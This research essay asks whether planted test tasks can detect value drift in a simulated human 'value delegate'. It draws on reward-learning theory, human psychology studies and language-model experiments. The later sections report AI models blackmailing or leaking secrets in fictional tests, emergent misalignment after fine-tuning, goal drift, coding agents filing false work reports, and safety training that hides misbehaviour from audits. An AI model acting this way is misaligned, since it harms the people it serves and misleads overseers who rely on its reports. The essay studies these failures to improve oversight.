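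The lucid delegate that has come to care only about the elegance of mathematical structures needs valid proofs at least as much as the original did. If it wants an AI outside the simulation to fill the world with such structures, it also needs accurate beliefs about that AI and about the people who might switch it off. A delegate with more ordinary but still unacceptable aims, such as favouring its simulated friends over everyone outside, also needs accurate beliefs to achieve them. All these delegates have a reason to remain value delegates, and they might lose that job by failing a planted task.

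Bostrom's argument has exceptions. Knowledge takes effort to acquire, and some of it doesn't help with a particular goal. Some agents also value ignorance of certain things. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, which swims as a larva until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. A delegate that drifted into wanting only comfort might likewise give up thinking it no longer needed, and its neglected proofs would raise the coupled share.

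Another of Bostrom's exceptions makes planted tasks a weaker test. An agent with access to reliable expert advice needs less intelligence of its own. In Christiano's construction, the delegate has a computer of unlimited speed, which could search for a proof of any theorem the checker planted. A confused delegate might hand in perfect work as long as it still knew how to use the computer. In the illustration, its failure rate would fall from 10% towards zero. The checker could forbid using the computer on some tasks, but would have to avoid revealing that they were planted.

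### Any reward fits any behaviour

Since planted tasks may miss a change in values, the checker might instead try to infer the delegate's values from everything it does. Researchers attempt something similar with people in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where a computer infers what a person was trying to achieve from their choices. This is difficult because people make mistakes. Somebody who misses a deadline may not have wanted to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without assumptions about how people make mistakes, a person's behaviour doesn't narrow down their values at all.

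A person can be described with three mathematical objects. The *policy*, π, gives the action the person takes in every possible situation. The *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person values it. The *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's reasoning, skill and bias. A planner and a reward function explain the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

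The theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. This holds because one such planner ignores the reward function and always produces π. A person's behaviour is therefore consistent with any values we propose for them, because they could have those values and plan without taking them into account.

A more troubling explanation has the same structure as the sensible one but reverses both the planner and the reward function. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. If planner p and reward function R explain the behaviour, then so do −p and −R, because the two minus signs cancel. A chess player who wins every game may want to win and be good at chess, or may want to lose and be so perfectly bad at losing that every move helps them win. Watching more games won't settle which is true,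 because the ambiguity remains even under Armstrong and Mindermann's assumption that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, does not rule out the chess player who wants to lose, even though that theory sounds absurdly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. By this measure, (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R), since a program can turn either into the other by adding two minus signs. Some of the simplest explanations are useless. In one, the person wants nothing and just carries out the policy. In another, the person's only desire at each moment is to do whatever the policy has them do next.

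They also argued that the explanation most people would find reasonable is more complicated than these, because it has to specify exactly how strong each bias is, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is a conjecture, as they acknowledged, and the weaker part of their case, since a sensible account of a person's values and biases might be the shortest description of that person's behavior. But the negative of that account would still be about as short, so we could not use simplicity to distinguish the person's values from their opposite.

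To choose between explanations, an observer needs beliefs about what people probably want and what counts as reasoning well. Armstrong and Mindermann called these beliefs *normative assumptions*. People make them about each other all the time, which is why they usually agree that the chess player wants to win.

*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's plainer account of the theorem, contains an example close to the problem of drift. A simple agent keeps pressing one button until somebody outside presses a switch, then keeps pressing a second button instead. The switch may override the agent's constant wish to press the first button, free it to press the second as it always wanted, or change what it wants. Armstrong compared these to coercive brain surgery, release from tiresome social obligations, and a change in which button gives pleasure, respectively. An observer who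 knows the agent's complete program still can't tell which description is right.

Two hundred years of solitude might affect a delegate the way the switch does. If the delegate then stops caring about its family, the solitude may have damaged its values, or it may have freed the delegate from a sense of duty that the original person privately resented.

### How much the checker already knows

The theorem applies in full only to an observer who assumes nothing, but the checker of a value delegate knows that it began as a copy of a particular person, whose opinions, habits and mistakes are partly on record. The pair (−p, −R) would require the copying process to reverse both the person's values and their reasoning, with the two reversals cancelling out exactly. A clean record can't exclude this, because a delegate that wanted to give wrong answers and always failed to would have the same record.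 The checker can still dismiss this possibility, because no known way of copying or changing a person would produce it.

One reader of Armstrong's account pointed out that a person with a knife in the kitchen makes a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves. The reader argued that this ordinary observation is enough to reject several of the absurd reward functions, and that a large set of such observations should leave a much smaller proportion of harmful ones. Armstrong replied that each assumption excludes only some of a vast number of candidates, and that excluding enough of them would amount to writing out the person's values by hand. The reader's point is stronger for a delegate than for a stranger, because the checker starts near the right answer, but Armstrong's reply still applies to candidates that differ only slightly from that answer.

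In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested a method that resembles planted tasks. They simulated 12 agents moving around small grids, where landing on certain squares added or subtracted points. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or easily tempted, and half of them also acted partly at random. For 7,000 grids, the researchers told a neural network what each square was worth, so that it could learn how the agent planned. For another 1,000, the network had to infer what the squares were worth from the agent's behaviour.

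Plans based on the inferred values earned on average 89.5% of the available points, compared with 79.7% when the network assumed that agents were rational apart from random mistakes. Another version, which had no grids of known value, still earned 86.4% when it started from the assumption that agents plan almost perfectly, but only 2.6% without that starting assumption. A modest assumption about the planner was therefore enough to make the method work in these simple worlds, and the poor result without it is what one would expect from the theorem.

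Planted tasks could show the checker how the delegate reasons, as the 7,000 grids did for the agents that Shah and colleagues studied. Shah and colleagues had to assume that an agent plans the same way across similar tasks, which they called a strong assumption because people may have different biases in different areas. They knew what their agents wanted in those grids, but the checker only presumes that the delegate wants to answer the planted tasks correctly, and doesn't know why. The delegate may want to serve the original, love theorems, or want to keep its job.

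If the method works anyway, and the checker learns that the delegate reasons well and answers sincerely, then the delegate's answers show roughly what it values now. If it says that suffering doesn't matter, it may have kept the original's deepest values and reasoned from them to a conclusion the original had missed. Or it may reason as well as before, but from values that have changed. Both explanations are believable, unlike in the case of the reversed chess player. Complete knowledge of the original's values would show which one is right, but anyone who had that knowledge would have little need for a delegate.

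Even a checker who knows exactly how an agent plans can't fully recover its reward function from its behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the proof that some changes to a reward function never alter behaviour, so collecting more data doesn't reveal them. For example, an agent might lose some reward on entering a room and regain it on the next step, with enough extra to offset the delay. The two changes cancel, so the agent behaves as it would have without them. Armstrong and Mindermann noted that an observer can resolve this kind of ambiguity by watching agents that plan perfectly in a wide enough range of environments. A checker who sees the delegate in only one simulated world lacks that range, and could miss a difference in values that would matter outside it.

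Knowing part of the true reward function in advance may help less than hoped. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers observers with such knowledge and finds that its analysis remains largely unchanged. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead proposed keeping every reward function that fits the evidence and choosing whatever does best if the worst of them is true. With a value delegate, this would mean acting only on conclusions whose results would be tolerable whether the delegate has understood more than the original or has drifted. That would be safer, but it would probably exclude many of the conclusions that surprise the original most, which are a large part of the reason for having a delegate.

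## Whether competence and values change together in people

A simulated person would start with human psychology, so the coupled share depends partly on whether people's abilities and characters change together. A good deal of evidence bears on this, but most of it concerns personality or conduct, which are only rough stand-ins for values.

### Scottish schoolchildren at 11 and 77

In June 1947, almost every child in Scotland born in 1936 sat the same 45-minute intelligence test. Researchers chose 1,208 of them by birthday for closer study and also gave each an individual intelligence test. When the children were about 14, their teachers rated them on six characteristics, including perseverance, conscientiousness and stability of moods. More than sixty years later, researchers in Edinburgh traced the survivors and tested those who were willing, so we can compare how stable ability and character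 were in the same group.

Ability stayed fairly stable. Deary and Brett (2015), in *Predicting and retrodicting intelligence between childhood and old age*, tested 131 of them at age 77. Childhood IQ correlated 0.72 with a test of reading irregularly spelled words aloud and 0.55 with a set of visual reasoning puzzles. Deary, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Effect sizes of APOE e4 on the same general cognitive ability test*, studied two related groups of Scots who took the same test in childhood and old age. In both groups, the correlation between scores at 11 and 79 was 0.64. Deary, Pattie and Starr (2013), in *The Stability of Intelligence From Age 11 to Age 90 Years*, followed 106 people for another decade and found that the correlation with their childhood scores was still 0.54. Correcting for the narrower range of ability among those who remained raises it to 0.67.

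The results for character were very different. Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, asked 171 members of the 1947 sample to rate themselves on the same six characteristics, and asked someone who knew each member well to rate them too. They combined the six ratings into one score for "dependability", which is roughly motivation and diligence. The teachers' scores correlated −0.04 with the self-ratings and −0.02 with the ratings by friends and relatives, so a teacher's rating of a 14-year-old's dependability did not predict how dependable that person would seem at 77.

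Ability may look more stable than character partly because the two were measured differently. The intelligence tests were long and had right answers, whereas each characteristic was a single rating on a five-point scale, made by different people at 14 and at 77. The teachers saw the pupils at school and may have thought better of the clever ones. Their dependability ratings correlated at almost 0.4 with IQ.

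At 77, people's ratings of their own dependability correlated only 0.48 with ratings made at about the same time by somebody close to them. This kind of noise lowers the observed correlation between ages. If the teachers' ratings were about as reliable as the later ones and measured the same trait, a true correlation of 0.5 between the ages would show up as about 0.24. With 171 people, the results near zero are hard to reconcile with a correlation between the ratings much above 0.13, and therefore with a true correlation much above 0.27. So measurement error could hide a modest amount of stability, but probably not as much as intelligence shows.

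Harris and colleagues reached a similar answer with a statistical model that tried to separate people's characteristics from the rating habits of each group of raters. The stability estimates were 0.26 for steadiness of mood and 0.22 for conscientiousness, but only the first was statistically significant. The other four characteristics showed no clear sign of stability. Harris and colleagues also pointed to a study in Hawaii in which teachers' ratings of children predicted the participants' own ratings of their conscientiousness and extraversion forty years later, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.29, so some stability can still be detected when the raters change.

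Another possible explanation is that the people who took part at age 77 were too alike. They had been more intelligent and more dependable than average as children, and a narrow range lowers correlations. But the variance in their IQ was 53% of that in the original sample, compared with 82% for dependability, and the correlations for intelligence were still high.

It is unclear how much of this applies to a value delegate, because the original would presumably be an adult, and much of the change in the Scottish sample probably happened as the teenagers grew up. In a study of middle-aged men that Harris and colleagues cite, scores on 13 personality scales correlated at between 0.28 and 0.74 over thirty years. A delegate might be about that stable for its first few decades, but it may have to think for millennia.

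These correlations also measure whether people keep their relative positions, so they miss any change that everyone shares. Among the Scots who took the test at 79, 87 and 90, the average score fell by about one standard deviation between 79 and 90, a large drop, but the people who did best at 79 still tended to do best at 90. If long isolation made every simulated person colder by the same amount, such a correlation would not show it.

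### Changes that happen together

Even perfect measurements of this sort would not tell a checker whether the people whose characters changed most are also the ones whose ability declined most. If ability is stable and character isn't, some people's characters must have changed without much change in their ability, but the two changes could still be correlated.

Liu and Lachman's *Changes in Cognition Are Related to Personality Changes* (2019) used a national survey of 4,268 Americans aged 35 to 85. It found that changes in personality over nine years were correlated with changes in memory and in executive functioning, the mental skills people use to plan and to control their attention. People with better cognitive functioning also tended to become more conscientious and agreeable and less neurotic. In *Personality Change Profiles and Changes in Cognition Among Middle-Aged and Older Adults*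 (2021), Stieger, Liu and colleagues grouped 2,652 people from the same survey by whether their traits had declined, held steady or increased over twenty years. According to the review *Personality and cognition across the lifespan*, such groups have shown different patterns of cognitive ageing.

*Do Depressive Traits and Hostility Predict Age-Related Decline in General Intelligence?* provides some evidence against a link between changes in competence and changes in values. It reports on people who took a full intelligence test several times over thirty years. The more hostile and depressive ones had lower scores, but their scores did not fall any faster. This evidence is limited because it relates the rate of decline to how hostile people were rather than to whether they were becoming more hostile.

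Competence and values probably do change together to some extent in ageing adults. Some of this link may not carry over to a delegate, though that is a judgement about causes, which the surveys don't establish. An ageing brain deteriorates in many places at once, which can affect a person's memory, patience and interest in others together. In a delegate, only errors spread over the whole simulated brain would have a similar effect.

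### Ability and honesty at work

Employers want to know whether capable people are also honest, and many give applicants an integrity test. These tests either ask openly about theft and past dishonesty or measure related traits such as conscientiousness. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) combined 665 correlations between test scores and behaviour at work. It estimated a correlation of 0.41 between applicants' scores and supervisors' later ratings of their job performance.

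Scores on integrity tests have almost no relation to intelligence. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter treated the correlation as zero when they compared methods of choosing employees in 1998. This is why adding an integrity test to an intelligence test helped so much, raising the correlation with job performance from 0.51 to 0.65.

Intelligence does not seem to predict misconduct much better. Erik Gonzalez-Mulé, Michael Mount and In-Sue Oh combined 35 results in 2014 and estimated a correlation of −0.02 between mental ability and counterproductive behaviour at work, such as theft or absenteeism. However, Stephan Dilchert and colleagues found in 2007 that applicants for law enforcement jobs who scored higher on a cognitive test later had fewer recorded incidents of misconduct. The higher scorers may have behaved better or just been better at not getting caught.

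How well integrity tests predict misconduct also depends on who reports it. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, repeated the analysis of these tests and found a correlation of 0.42 with misconduct that people admitted to, but only 0.11 with misconduct that others reported and 0.15 with employers' records. Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012), in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well*, objected that the new analysis covered only part of the data and included scales that weren't integrity tests. But their own 1993 analysis had also found a higher correlation for admissions (0.58) than for outside measures (0.32). The correlation with admissions may be higher partly because people describe themselves consistently on two questionnaires.

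The near-zero correlation between ability and integrity means that a delegate's skill at proofs gives a checker little reason to trust its character. The correlation is less informative about drift, because ability and honesty could be unrelated across a workforce and still decline together in a worker who starts drinking.

### Patient EVR

Neurologists have studied people whose conduct changed abruptly while their test scores stayed stable. The best known is a patient called EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in *Severe disturbance of higher cognition after bilateral frontal lobe ablation* (1985). EVR was a successful accountant, a married father and a respected member of his church. When he was 35, surgeons removed a large benign tumour, along with tissue from the underside and inner surface of both frontal lobes.

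Afterwards, against his family's advice, he went into business with a man of doubtful reputation and went bankrupt. He lost several jobs because he was late and disorganised. His marriage ended, and a second one, also against his relatives' advice, soon failed. He could spend hours comparing restaurants' menus and seating without choosing where to have dinner.

His intelligence scores were still well above average, his memory was good, and he did well on a card-sorting test that doctors often use to detect frontal damage. In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested him on problems closer to his difficulties. They asked him to think of ways to handle awkward social situations, predict the results and reason about moral dilemmas. He did at least as well as healthy people. A checker who had planted any of these tasks would have found nothing wrong.

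Other tests detected the change. Damasio and colleagues found that EVR and similar patients lacked the usual slight rise in sweating when they looked passively at disturbing pictures. In 1994, Antoine Bechara and colleagues had similar patients draw cards from four decks for play money. Two decks paid $100 a card but had penalties so large that players lost money on them overall, while the other two paid $50 a card and left players ahead. Healthy players gradually moved to the better decks, but the patients kept returning to the worse ones.

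Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah later questioned what the card game measures. The bad decks pay well at first, so players have to unlearn an early preference. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards to remove that early advantage, patients with damage in the same region played normally. The game may therefore detect trouble with unlearning rather than the indifference to future consequences that Bechara and colleagues had inferred. A checker could still use the game, because it has a right answer and a task can reveal damage that also affects values without measuring values directly.

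Whether EVR's values had changed is also uncertain. He could still explain what a decent person should do, and may have lost only the ability to act on it. A delegate's job is to give answers, so one with his injury might still give fairly good ones. But in 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues reported that six patients with damage in this region gave different answers from other people. The patients were more willing to approve of directly harming one person to save several, for example by smothering a crying baby to keep soldiers from finding a hidden group. Some philosophers also approve of such harm, so nobody can simply mark these answers wrong.

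A similar change happens gradually in the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, a brain disease in which people may lose tact, sympathy or restraint well before their memory fails. Teresa Torralva and colleagues (2009) studied patients who still scored well on a general cognitive screening test. These patients did about as well as healthy people on most standard tests, but worse on tasks that resembled daily life, such as running a set of errands or dividing their time among several jobs in an imaginary hotel. They also had trouble noticing when a character in a story said something tactless.

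As the disease spreads, ordinary tests detect it too. Planted logic problems might likewise reveal spreading damage in a delegate, but only after its judgement had been unsound for some time. The checker would then have to discard the delegate's earlier conclusions as well, without knowing how far back to go.

These cases show that damage to a small part of a human brain can alter conduct and some moral judgements while leaving general intelligence almost unchanged. That makes them good evidence about faulty copies, but much weaker evidence about a healthy delegate that changes its mind by thinking. They are also a reason to add planted tasks on social perception and open-ended planning to the usual logic problems.

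### Ethics professors

Philosophers who specialise in ethics may be the closest thing to professional value delegates. They spend their careers reasoning about what people should do, so if skill at moral reasoning went with good conduct, we would expect them to behave better than other people.

In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust studied whether ethicists behave better than other professors. They asked ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other subjects for their opinions on matters such as voting, giving to charity, eating meat and keeping in touch with their mothers, and then about their own behavior. They checked some of the answers against voting records and sent the professors emails that appeared to come from students to see who would reply. Overall, the ethicists behaved no better than the others.

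The ethicists did hold different opinions on some questions. About 60% of them rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with about 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet the groups showed no statistically detectable difference in how many had eaten such meat at their last evening meal. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study in German-speaking countries in 2019 and found broadly similar results, except that ethicists there reported eating less meat.

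Much of this evidence rests on what professors chose to report about fairly minor duties, and it compares people who had already chosen different careers. Philosophy may have changed the ethicists' opinions, or people with unusual opinions may be drawn to ethics. Still, the evidence counts against the hope that a delegate will become more trustworthy simply by getting better at moral argument. It also suggests that watching how a delegate treats its simulated neighbours would be a poor substitute for planted tasks, because the delegate's opinions could change a lot while its daily habits stayed the same.

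An experiment with students is a closer example of people changing through thinking. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned some university classes to discuss the ethics of eating meat and others to discuss charitable giving. Among students in the meat classes, the share of campus food purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while in the charity classes it stayed at 52%. The researchers did not test the students' reasoning before and after, but there is no obvious reason an argument about vegetarianism would make them worse at logic.

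Most of these students would probably accept the change as an improvement, so it isn't necessarily drift. But reading and argument could also lead a delegate to values its original would find repugnant. This is the kind of drift that ordinary ability tests would be least likely to detect and that a delegate has the most opportunity to undergo.

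## Competence and values in language models

Researchers have measured both the competence and the conduct of many language models, which provides some evidence about whether the two change together. But these models are poor substitutes for a simulated person. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text by many people, then train it further, usually to act as a helpful assistant. The model starts with the ability to imitate many characters, including the assistant, whereas a value delegate would start with one person's character.

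Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic investigated why the company's Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they concluded that safety training had not covered such situations, so the models fell back on what they had learned about AIs from ordinary text, probably including a lot of science fiction. The models misbehaved more often when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude, whereas renaming a simulated person would presumably do little to their values.

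A model also has no original person who could accept or reject a change in it, so it can't have value drift in the strict sense. Researchers can still measure whether a model's conduct gets worse by the researchers' standards, and whether its ability falls at the same time. The results are relevant to the coupled share, meaning the share of value drift that comes with a loss of ability, but the figures won't apply to a simulated brain.

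### Comparing different models

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) worried that developers could present ordinary gains in ability as gains in safety. To detect this, they ranked models by capability and by their scores on each safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. They called the result the test's *capabilities correlation*. To measure capability, they took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, put the tests on a common scale, and found the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as a single capability score. A negative correlation means that more capable models tended to be less safe.

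MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two tests of how well models satisfy human preferences, had capabilities correlations of 78.7% and 62.1%. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. People prefer clever answers, so these "alignment" tests reward competence directly. Models that do better on bounded tasks probably score better on them for this reason, rather than because ability brings good values, so the correlations offer a checker little reassurance.

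In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models released in 2024 and 2025 and found that the more knowledgeable ones tended to behave worse. They gave the models two knowledge exams and had each make 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail somebody or leak secrets. Mistral-Large did so in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. The correlation between knowledge and good behaviour was −0.44.

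Knowledge did predict success at multi-step retail tasks, with a correlation of +0.60. Scores on one of the exams also correlated at +0.71 with how accurately models told safe from unsafe conduct in records of other agents' work. More knowledgeable models were therefore better at recognising bad conduct but no better at avoiding it, which is similar to the finding about ethics professors.

The negative correlation became much weaker when Wang and colleagues added 19 models. The correlation was +0.07 among the additions and −0.16 across all 40 models. The change could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference between the original and combined correlations ran from −0.25 to +0.78. The data don't show that newer models behave differently as a group. A small sample had misled the researchers before, when two of their safety measures seemed to conflict across seven models, with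 a correlation of −0.64, but were unrelated across 18. These results give a checker no good reason to expect knowledgeable models to behave better or worse than others.

Even a firm correlation between ability and conduct across models wouldn't give the coupled share, because it doesn't show how any one model changes. Developers give their models different abilities and put different amounts of work into safety, which could hide a link within each model. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores behaved differently depending on who had made them. To learn whether ability and conduct change together, researchers have to change the conduct of one model and measure its ability before and after.

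### Long working sessions

A model's behaviour can change during a long session even though its internal settings stay the same, because it responds to everything in the session so far. Such a session is the closest existing parallel to a delegate's long reflection, though it lasts hours rather than millennia.

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 57 real working sessions, mostly in programming. At chosen points, the researchers copied the session so far, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the work. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual manner of an assistant, which tends to disclaim personal preferences. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length.

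In a test of one 9,643-step session on 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The largest average gap among the fully tested models was 0.83. In an extension in September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6. The drop usually appeared early and did not keep growing, but its size is uncertain. Across the whole collection, the main model's average gap was only 0.165, and the five families of judging models disagreed about whether scores dropped at all.

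The models did not get worse at the task. Ding and colleagues tested how accurately three models filled in the details of their next command to a software tool. The models were more accurate after the real session than after an unrelated one of the same length. The researchers attributed this to useful information in the real session's history. When they counted missing and unreadable commands as failures, the gain was statistically significant for only one model.

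Other tasks did reveal a change. When the researchers asked for only a single command, some models added chatty introductions or wrote far more than they had after the filler. A checker would have noticed this by planting strict formatting tasks, but might have seen only good work by planting programming steps.

Ding and colleagues claim only to measure the manner of a model's answers, and saying that it likes Python is very different from having bad values. Nearly every model they tried returned to its usual manner after a short reminder that it was an AI assistant, with an example of the required format. A reminder would probably not be enough to reverse the changes in a delegate after two hundred years of loneliness.

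In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing what models aim for. They told models to maximize the profit of an imaginary hedge fund, then sent them messages urging them to protect the environment instead. They scored drift from 0, when a model invested everything according to its assigned goal, to 1, when it invested everything against that goal. Over 30 steps, all the newer models stayed close to 0, and only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted.

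The newer models then took over from GPT-4o-mini, with the record of its drift in their context. Several continued in the same direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal within ten steps. The effect was weaker in a second simulation, in which models ranked hospital patients by priority.

In another version, the models had to pursue low emissions first and then profit. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, many of them recognised the new goal and put new money into profitable shares, but failed to sell the environmental shares already in the fund. A delegate would go wrong in a similar way if it reasoned well from a bad premise it had adopted long before.

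Menon and colleagues also gave the models a short test in which the operator's instructions set one goal and a user's message set the opposite one. Qwen3-235B did fairly well on this test but drifted readily in several of the longer simulations. The Gemini models usually followed the user in the test, yet resisted drift better. Obedience to the operator in the short test was thus a poor guide to whether a model would keep to the operator's goal in the longer simulations. The study did not measure competence separately, and its models were following instructions in a prompt, which differs from valuing something for its own sake.

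### Moral verdicts without an answer key

Researchers can test moral reasoning without knowing the right answer by changing details that shouldn't matter. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to four models in 48,000 simulated conversations. Each conversation concerned one of 200 dilemmas, with one argument for an action and one against it. The researchers varied the order of the arguments, whether they came in one message or two, and whether the user had already expressed an opinion. Another model then rated the final advice from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it).

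Remarks about the weather made no difference, but swapping the order of the arguments reversed the recommendation in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model. The models tended to favour whichever argument came last, mainly when the two came in separate messages. Presenting the arguments in two messages instead of one reversed the recommendation in 10–24% of cases. Three of the models also moved towards the user's stated opinion, by up to 6.5% of the scale on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift.

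This method needs no answer key, so a checker could use it on a delegate. It would expose a delegate whose moral judgement had become erratic, but it could miss one that had adopted a repugnant principle and applied it consistently, whatever the order of the arguments.

The results also show that drift is hard to recognise by comparing verdicts. If a delegate approves of something in year 100 and condemns it in year 5,000, its values may have changed, or it may have heard the arguments in a different order. The checker would first need to know how often the original person reverses a verdict for such reasons. Tennant and colleagues used conversations of at most five turns, so they did not observe lasting change. They also did not measure whether performance on checkable tasks held up.

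### Narrow training with broad effects

Further training can change a model much more than a long session does. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for cases where training on a narrow task makes a model behave worse in many other areas.

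Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured both ability and conduct. They trained eight models separately on each of 13 narrow datasets. They then tested the trained models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, excluding items on the subject each model had been trained on. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained the models on good answers to the same questions, which caused almost no broad change. They measured ability with science questions, arithmetic word problems and instruction-following tests.

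Each score is the change in a model's rate of misbehavior divided by the most that rate could have risen. For example, a model that misbehaved on 20% of items before training and 40% afterwards would score 0.25, because its rate rose by 20 percentage points out of a possible 80. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets.

| Model | Shift towards misbehaviour | Change in ability (percentage points) | Change in share of coherent answers (percentage points) |
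|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B all behaved noticeably worse after training, while their ability hardly changed or even rose slightly. Llama's ability score fell by 1.7 points, which would mean about one extra failure in 50 planted tasks of the same kind, and a checker could easily miss that. Ministral lost more ability, and Domingues and colleagues caution that this may explain part of its high score for misbehaviour.

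The same experiment also gives some reason to think planted tasks could work. One of the eight kinds of misbehaviour was giving false answers to factual questions, many of them based on common misconceptions. Llama's shift on these was 0.41, so planted questions of this sort would probably have revealed a change that arithmetic did not. Most of the models also gave many more confused or rambling answers, although the increase did not closely match the size of the shift in conduct.

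False answers and broader misbehaviour may be connected. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose with the severity of the mathematical errors, from 4% after training on mild errors to more than 60% after the worst ones, while scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

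A planted mathematics problem could have exposed the kinds of error this model had learned, but only if the checker asked for a written answer. The model repeated those kinds of error in its written answers, but it still gave a higher probability to the right option in multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught the model false versions of 12 facts from recent news, one at a time. They estimated from its internal activity how strongly it still represented the true version. The stronger that representation was, the more the model misbehaved, with a correlation of 0.96 when they left out one exception. Teaching the same falsehood as part of a coherent story usually did less damage. The model showed no clear loss of other knowledge, so a planted question would probably have had to concern the altered fact to detect the change.

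Training can alter a model's conduct even when the material contains nothing false or harmful. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares two models with versions of them that were trained further, 121 of one and 92 of the other. Training on tasks that were not necessarily harmful often changed the models' conduct, improving it in some categories and worsening it in others.

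These experiments show that a model's behavior can change a great deal while its scores on standard ability tests stay almost the same. They are better evidence about damage from outside than about reflection, because somebody deliberately altered the models. In many of the experiments, the models were also trained on bad answers, which gives a checker something to look for that a delegate's reflection might not.

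### Good work and false reports

A checker will often have to rely on a delegate's report on its own work. Reports by coding agents, which are language models that write and run software, can be unreliable even when much of the work is sound. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of what the agents had done. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported.

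In one session outside this sample, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 genuine tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done. But it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the change the user had asked for never arrived. If the tests had been planted tasks, the checker would have given the agent a perfect score even though its report was false.

Yang and colleagues concluded that an agent's success at a task does not establish that its report is faithful. They argued this from individual cases and did not measure how often successful and unsuccessful agents made false claims. Success and faithfulness may well be connected, because an agent that has finished everything has less to exaggerate. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Many of these could have been honest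 mistakes, and distinguishing them from lies is a problem for honesty probes.

Comparing reports with records helps detect false claims. Yang and colleagues built a detector that makes this comparison using a list of common kinds of false claim, and it found 87% of the unfaithful claims. The same underlying model found 60% when simply asked to look for them. A delegate's checker could similarly use the simulation's logs to test, say, a claim that the delegate had read every major objection to a theory. The logs would be much less help in testing a claim that the delegate's values had not changed.

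### Training on the test

Checks become less informative when people use them to correct the agent as well as to measure it. Kutasov and colleagues first tried to stop the blackmail by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the model had behaved well in scenarios much like those in the tests. This reduced misbehaviour on the tests from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well reduced it to 3%.

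But training on these scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues warned that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

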